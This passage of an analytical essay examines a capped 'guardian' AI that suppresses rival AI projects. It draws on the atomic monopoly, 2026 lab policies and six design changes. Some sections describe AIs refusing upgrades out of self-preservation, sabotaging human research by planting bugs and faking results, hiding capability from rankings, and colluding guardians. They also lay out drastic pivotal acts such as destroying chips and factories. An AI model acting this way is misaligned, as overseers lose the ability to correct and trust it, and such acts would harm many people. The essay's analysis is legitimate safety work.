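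The Americans did detect the test quickly. On 3 September an Air Force weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive debris on filter paper, and scientists traced it to an atomic explosion. But by then the bomb had already been built. A warning that late would reach a guardian only after the rival had crossed the resistance threshold.

One commenter on Herd's essay used this history to argue that a government with a lead in AI might not suppress its rivals either. Attacking another country's project is a hostile act that could start a war, and leaders may be unsure whether it is necessary or underestimate how far the project has got. All of this applied to the United States in the 1940s, which also had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, incomplete knowledge of where the Soviet plants were, and allies in Western Europe whom the Soviet army could have attacked in return.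 The mistaken forecast made restraint easier, because a government that believes it has five years before a rival catches up has little reason to start such a war immediately.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb also did not make the Soviet Union obedient. During the monopoly, the Soviets blockaded West Berlin for almost 11 months from June 1948.

After the Soviet test, American officials argued about whether to stand still or develop a hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, who had led the 1946 board on atomic control, now chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, sent Truman the commission's divided advice. The commission expected a hydrogen bomb to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It thought the Soviet Union could probably build one about as quickly as the United States could.

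Three of the five Atomic Energy Commission members, including Lilienthal, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb at that time. Lilienthal argued that the growing stockpile of atomic bombs was enough to deter the Soviet Union. Henry Smyth added that a decision not to build the weapon was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean disagreed, because publicly giving up the weapon would grant the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. He and Lewis Strauss wanted to hold secret talks on international control first, then build the bomb if the talks failed and the defence establishment agreed. Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950.

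Lilienthal was in effect proposing to cap the type of weapon but not the number, which is much like fixing a guardian's intelligence while letting its hardware grow. His argument is reasonable for a country that only has to deter attacks, because it just needs enough bombs to make an attack a bad idea, even if another country has better ones. But a guardian has to prevent dangerous rivals from existing, and a rival it can only deter has already escaped its control. Dean's worry therefore applies more strongly to a guardian than it did to the United States.

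The analogy is weak in other ways. The United States never stopped improving its weapons, and it had no mandate to suppress every rival. Atomic bombs don't design better atomic bombs, so catching up did not let the Soviet Union race ahead. A nuclear test in the atmosphere leaves debris that planes can collect thousands of kilometres away, but a successful final test of an AI could go unnoticed outside the building. The monopoly is good evidence that a leader can badly misjudge how long its lead will last. We can learn little from it about whether suppression would have worked, because the Americans didn't try it.

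### How AI developers treated their leads in 2026

AI companies have also had to decide whether to hold back while competitors catch up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a February 2026 rewrite of its policy on catastrophic risks, covers the case in which the company has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. In that case, Anthropic would delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

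Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Under one of them, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors at this level have strong safety measures, it would delay until its own were at least as good. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

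GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The new rule has a similar weakness, because Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, with no numerical threshold, and a company that wants to keep developing has a reason to decide that its lead is small.

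An Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people would be upset to see the company move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". The post added that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. A critic replied in a LessWrong comment that the old text read as an unconditional commitment, and that making it conditional was a massive change. A capped guardian is much closer to the commitment Anthropic gave up, because it doesn't improve whatever its rivals do.

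OpenAI held back in a different way, by limiting access to the most advanced cyber capabilities of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model the company rated as reaching its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, a level that raises questions about models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that a group of testers would get these capabilities first, and that a programme called Daybreak Blue would later extend access for defensive work. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

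These limits determine who can use the company's lead, and the company can keep improving its models while they are in place. They may still serve part of a guardian's purpose, because they give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have equally good tools. That time lasts only until another developer releases a similar model with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI has also temporarily slowed its own research. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case. The company says its stricter security standards have caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research.

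Both companies were willing to make some sacrifices, but neither promised to stop advancing while others overtook it. This is some evidence that competition makes a lasting cap hard to keep. It is weaker evidence about a guardian, which would not lose customers by pausing, as a company would, and whose job would be to shut down competitors, which a company has no right to do. If the guardian succeeded, it would remove much of the pressure that these companies describe.

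The guardian's makers might still face pressure to make it more capable. If they kept the ability to lift the cap, they would be most tempted to do so when the guardian's lead seemed to be running out. They would then have very little time to check whether a more capable guardian was safe.

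## Which changes to the design would keep the guardian effective?

The guardian's makers could build a change into the design from the start, rather than wait to lift the cap until its lead has nearly gone. This section compares six such changes, all of which have drawbacks.

### An expiry date and a handover

An expiry date and a handover, as in Goertzel's design, would mean that the guardian's lead only has to last for the term and that nobody has to accept permanent stagnation. A term shorter than his 200 years would be far easier to defend. A 100-fold lead lasts 20 years if rivals' effective compute grows by less than 26% a year, and ten years if it grows by less than 58%. Rahman assumes growth of 1.5× a year, or 50%, for restricted research, which would just about fit a ten-year term.

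If the 200-year term ends and people still don't know how to create a good Singularity, Goertzel would launch the nanny again for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a better condition for handing over. That works only if the nanny still has a lead. Against rivals that grow 1% a year, a 100-fold lead would shrink to about 14-fold after one term and 1.9-fold after two, and it would disappear during the third.

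It would be better to allow an early handover if people learn to build a safe superintelligence before the 200 years are up. The words "within 200 years" already seem to allow this, but Goertzel would wait. If people learned how after only 20 years, he would have them wait the other 180. He says that if the nanny is working well, nobody will die in the meantime and everyone will be having a pretty good time. But people who know how to build a safe superintelligence probably also know how to build an unsafe one, and the guardian would have to hold them all back for those 180 years.

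An early handover needs a test of which AI should take over. Goertzel's mandate requires only that the successor be more intelligent than the guardian, so a hostile rival that had overtaken the guardian would qualify. A better test would also examine the successor's goals, but the guardian would have trouble judging the goals of an AI more intelligent than itself.

The moratorium in Herd's plan, from *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, has no fixed end date. An early AGI enforces it until its owners work out how to give an AI good values of its own, instead of making it follow orders. They then launch a superintelligence that acts independently, before somebody ruthless gains control. Any plan of this kind postpones the problem of making a very capable AI safe, and works only if people can solve that problem while the moratorium lasts. To do so, they must carry out some of the research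 that the guardian forbids to everyone else and keep the results from leaking.

### A cap that rises with the rivals

A relative cap would let the guardian improve, but only enough to stay a set margin ahead of its strongest rival. With a margin of 10, a guardian whose strongest rival has effective compute *R* may have up to 10*R*. This addresses the loss of the lead directly, but the guardian would have to improve as fast as its strongest rival, which could be the most reckless project in the world. If that rival triples its effective compute every year, the guardian must do the same, and after five years it will have 243 times as much as it started with.

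The relative cap works much better as a backup to suppression than as a substitute for it. Suppose the makers upgrade the guardian every time its strongest rival doubles, and each upgrade has a 1% chance of corrupting the guardian's goals. If suppression holds rivals to 5% growth a year, the guardian needs three upgrades in 50 years, with about a 3% chance that at least one corrupts its goals. If rivals triple every year, it needs 79 upgrades, and the chance rises to about 55%.

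The guardian also has to measure its rivals, including the hidden ones. If it keeps its effective compute at 10 times what it measures in a rival, a rival that conceals 90% of its effective compute has already caught up. A rival could instead exaggerate its compute and push the guardian into a risky upgrade it didn't need.

The guardian's margin over its rivals has to be larger than the factor by which they grow during one upgrade, because even perfect measurements go out of date while the makers build and test it. Suppose an upgrade takes a year and the guardian starts with 10 times its rivals' effective compute. By the time the upgrade is ready, the guardian would have 3.3 times as much as rivals that grow 3× a year, but only a sixth as much as rivals that grow 60× a year.

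Measuring rivals might also speed them up. Turchin and colleagues cite Bostrom's finding that a race slows down when the teams know neither their own capabilities nor one another's. Under a relative cap, every upgrade would let all the rivals estimate how far the strongest of them had got.

### Would the guardian accept its upgrades?

A relative cap assumes that the guardian is willing to improve when it needs to. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives a reason to doubt this. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston. He starts from the standard argument that advanced AI endangers people. A capable AI could have almost any goal, most goals make power and resources useful, and nobody knows how to give a more capable system the goals they want. All of this also holds for an AI that is considering whether to build a better AI. The successor might take its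 resources or destroy it. (Salib treats words such as "fear" as metaphors for how such a system would act.)

Salib thinks an AI couldn't solve this problem by copying its programmed goal into its successor, though being able to do so seems to be an advantage over human developers. Training often gives an AI goals that differ from the programmed one. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, in a setting that always had more chests than keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves. Such goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, so an AI couldn't reliably transfer them to a redesigned successor. An AI that retrained itself instead of building a separate machine would run the same risk of changing its goals.

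A guardian that reasoned this way would have a strong motive to keep its cap, so it would be less likely to break the cap when a rival is about to win. It would have the same motive to refuse upgrades that its makers thought necessary.

Suppose the guardian expects a 20% chance that an upgrade will give it the wrong goals, considers that outcome as bad as defeat, and expects a successful upgrade to remove the danger from its rival. Suppose also that its chance of losing equals the rival's share of their combined effective compute, as in the simple war model used earlier. It should then refuse the upgrade until it has only four times the rival's effective compute, when the chance of defeat is also 20%. That leaves about 15 months before parity if the rival grows 3× a year, but only about four months if it grows 60× a year. A year-long upgrade would finish about three months before parity in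 the first case and about eight months after it in the second.

The economist Joshua Gans reached a related conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In the model, stronger agents take what weaker ones have, and an AI can improve only by switching on other, specialised AIs. An AI that makes paperclips won't switch on a specialist in gaining power, because the specialist would keep all the resources. It will switch on research AIs, because it can withhold resources from them. By the same logic, a guardian would use research assistants to keep up with the science but would not create an enforcer stronger than itself. Gans acknowledges that his result fails if an AI can improve itself and still commit to its original goals.

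### Would rival AIs hold back too?

Salib's argument also applies to the guardian's rivals, which helps the guardian. He expects AIs to understand the danger of self-improvement before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can do it safely. If the decision were left to the AIs, progress would then level off for a while at roughly human ability. A guardian somewhat more intelligent than people might not face an equally intelligent rival until somebody worked out how to make self-improvement safe.

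Salib suggests that these AIs could also interfere with human researchers by corrupting data, planting bugs, damaging hardware or producing false results that lead to dead ends. They would have an extra motive, because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Such AIs would be doing part of the guardian's job, but nobody would have chosen their goals for that purpose.

Manheim's *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* makes a similar argument, addressed partly to future AI systems. He points out that a model that helps build its successor isn't really improving itself, because the company will throw it away when the successor is ready. *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for a very fast takeoff) makes the general point that the arguments that alignment is hard don't depend on how intelligent people are, so they should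 also persuade an AI.

There is little direct evidence for any of this. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* described a tabletop exercise in which people playing misaligned AIs refused to start a takeoff because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. This shows that the argument persuades some people, but not that it would persuade AIs. Salib's own evidence is old. He wrote his first draft in May 2023, and the published version describes GPT-4 as able to explain the danger but not yet very good at AI research. AI systems have since taken on a fast-growing share of the programming in such research, so they don't seem to be refusing it in general. That doesn't refute Salib, because these systems don't decide whether their developers build a successor.

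Other commenters on Manheim's post raised several objections:

- An AI may reason as human developers do, that if it refuses, another company's AI will go ahead anyway. Developers also have an incentive to produce AIs that believe current safety methods are good enough.
- Developers could train the refusals out. Manheim replied that this is harder if the AI can tell training tasks from real work.
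- An AI only slightly more intelligent than people might solve alignment, and then it could improve itself without fear.
- An AI could improve in small steps, building on the methods that produced it. One commenter guessed that a lead of a few months would let it do this carefully and still outpace everyone else.
- AIs that expect their developers to delete them may prefer to gamble on a successor.

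Salib answers the first objection by arguing that AIs might coordinate better than people, because they could show one another their code or predict what exact copies of themselves would do. He adds that there might be very few of them at first. This reply doesn't seem to me enough to answer the small-steps objection, and he concedes part of that objection when he calls faster hardware a "relatively limited and low-risk" kind of improvement.

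Even if Salib is right about most AIs, that may not be enough, because the guardian needs nearly all its rivals to hold back. If 20 projects each have an AI with an independent 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 refuse is about 12%. Human developers could also push ahead without the AI's help, as Salib acknowledges. His argument is a reason to expect rivals to improve somewhat more slowly, but a guardian's makers shouldn't rely on it.

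### Growth in everything except intelligence

The makers could hold the guardian's general intelligence constant while letting its knowledge, hardware and number of copies grow. More knowledge would help it recognise new kinds of AI project, and more hardware would help it search and respond faster.

If better algorithms cut the size of a dangerous project to a third every year, the guardian has to become three times as good each year at finding each small site to keep its overall chance of detection constant. If that takes three times as many copies of the guardian, it needs about 59,000 times as many after ten years. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3× a year, so the guardian could barely keep up, and only while chip factories, which could also supply its rivals, continued to expand.

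Turchin and colleagues suggest that a leader could get ahead in hardware and training data, partly to leave less for others. A guardian that bought most of the world's new chips would be searching for rivals and depriving them of hardware at the same time. They also propose selling cheap "robotic brains", safe AIs that don't improve themselves but can do almost any task a customer needs. That would weaken the economic case for building other AIs. However, rivals could also buy them and distil their own models from the outputs.

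Copies of the guardian would not necessarily cooperate. Salib notes that if an AI's goal refers to itself, an exact copy is a competitor. Goertzel's nanny has a mandate to prevent technologies that threaten *its* ability to carry out its goals, so a copy with the same mandate might treat the original as a threat. The makers would have to write the goals for the whole group. Salib adds that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways their members don't intend, and that a mind running at very high speed might develop new priorities.

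This change works as long as quantity can substitute for insight, and it restores much of the power that some people wanted the cap to limit.

### One intervention, then shutdown

The makers could also build a guardian for a single pivotal act, the kind of drastic step that Herd's first AGI owners might attempt. An often-cited example is destroying every GPU in the world. The guardian would act once and then switch itself off, so it wouldn't need to understand future research, watch people for decades or remain in charge of the world.

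The effect of an intervention fades because people can rebuild. The formula for how long a lead lasts also gives how long an intervention delays rivals, if the cut in their effective compute replaces the lead. If an intervention destroyed 99.9% of all AI chips, and hardware then grew 4.5× a year while algorithms improved 3× a year, rivals would regain their previous effective compute in 2.7 years.

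Destroying the chip factories as well would delay rivals for longer. Suppose the factories take ten years to replace, and algorithms meanwhile improve only 1.5× a year because researchers have few chips. When production resumes, better algorithms let each chip do as much as about 58 did before, and rivals recover in another year and a half. Each intervention would then last 11.5 years, so covering 200 years would take 18 of them. The machine would have to stay on after the first to carry out the other 17, which would make it a capped guardian again. Its later targets would also be harder to find, because people would rebuild with the first attack in mind.

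Turchin and colleagues discuss an extreme version, in which nuclear explosions at high altitude destroy unshielded electronics everywhere. Manufacturing and distribution would stop, and many people could starve. If civilisation recovered, it could build AI again, so they conclude that even a successful attempt "would likely be temporary". They also consider computer viruses that could destroy chip factories or shut down the internet. These would do less harm but wouldn't erase what people know about building AI.

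The shutdown is itself a problem. Gans points out that an AI built to gain power can't be certain that its work is finished, and that switching off is irreversible. If it thinks it may still be needed, it has a reason to stay on and keep gathering power. Its makers would need a shutdown that doesn't depend on the machine's judgement of success. They would also need people to use the time well, for example by agreeing on a treaty before the factories reopened.

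### A cap on whoever leads

In June 2026, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else has access to it (Howard, 2026). The cap would move from one developer to another as the rankings changed. He wrote that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", and that the rule would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard himself doesn't want to slow down AI self-improvement, but he argued that a company that does, and has the best model, should start by restricting itself, and he accused Anthropic of doing the opposite.

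The frontier would stand still only until another laboratory passed the leader. Suppose *n* equally matched laboratories would each normally improve by a factor of *a* each year, and the leader stops frontier work completely, which is more than Howard asks. The laboratories take turns in the lead, so each is stopped for 1/*n* of the time, and the frontier grows by a factor of *a*^((*n*−1)/*n*) each year. If *a* is 3, the frontier grows 1.7× a year with two laboratories, 2.4× with five and 2.7× with ten, compared with 3× without the rule. The rule therefore has little effect when many laboratories compete.

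A laboratory about to take the lead would also have a reason to hide its best model or make it do badly on tests, so whoever runs the ranking would face the same measurement problem as under a relative cap.

If the rule applied to a guardian, a rival that overtook it would have to stop improving in turn. The cap would no longer bind only the guardian, but the guardian would have to enforce the rule on a project that had just become more capable than itself. Giving everyone else access to the guardian's model would help rivals overtake it sooner, because they could use it for research and copy its abilities. The rule might work among a few developers who had all agreed to it and could inspect one another, but it wouldn't restrain a secret project.

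### Several guardians

The last change is to build several capped guardians that watch one another as well as everyone else. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes the hope that AIs which critique and supervise one another could protect human interests even if no single one were safe. It compares the people in charge to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company and gets the candidates to evaluate each other.

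Having different countries build separate guardians would help most with mistakes in a guardian's goals. When someone suggested to Goertzel that the developers of his proposed "AI Nanny" might secretly make it obey only them, he replied that others might then capture and torture them for the password, and that an open, international project would reduce the risk. With separate guardians, no single hidden password would give anyone control of the world. The guardians could also check that none of them had exceeded its cap on self-improvement.

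How well a group of guardians detects rivals depends on its voting rule. Suppose each of three guardians independently misses 30% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Rule for acting | Dangerous projects missed | Harmless projects stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One guardian alone | 30% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 3% |
| At least two of three | 22% | 0.03% |

The benefit of using three guardians instead of one depends on their having different blind spots, which is less likely if they have the same intelligence cap and similar training. They can pool their hardware, but none of them becomes more intelligent, so a rival that can outwit one may soon outwit them all.

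Multiple guardians could also fight one another. Turchin and colleagues call a world with two dominant AIs only "semi-stable", like the Cold War, and leave open whether a larger group would stay in balance, go to war or end up under one dictator. They think a lasting balance requires AIs that benefit from cooperation, have a peaceful way of settling disputes and hold different final goals. But different goals would make it harder for the guardians to agree on when to act. If the guardians could coordinate as well as Salib expects, by showing one another their code, they could also collude against the people they were supposed to protect.

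The table compares all six changes with the original capped guardian.

| Change | Detection | Suppression | Need for a freeze | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry and handover | No better | No better | Only until the handover | The length of the term, if the lead lasts that long |
| Relative cap | Keeps up if the guardian can measure hidden rivals | Keeps up if upgrades arrive in time | Lower, but slower rivals mean fewer risky upgrades | Until an upgrade goes wrong, comes late or meets a refusal |
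| Growth in everything except intelligence | Better, except for methods it can't understand | Faster and stronger | Lower at first, high as rivals near parity | Longer, but still limited |
| One intervention, then shutdown | Has to find the targets only once | Strong once, then none | People must impose their own afterwards | About 3 to 12 years in the examples |
| Cap on whoever leads | Needs an honest ranking of every developer | Weak against a rival that has overtaken the guardian | Slows the frontier without stopping it | Short unless every leader complies |
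| Several guardians | Better if their blind spots differ | Safer if one goes wrong, slower if they must agree | About the same | About the same lead, with less risk from a single error |
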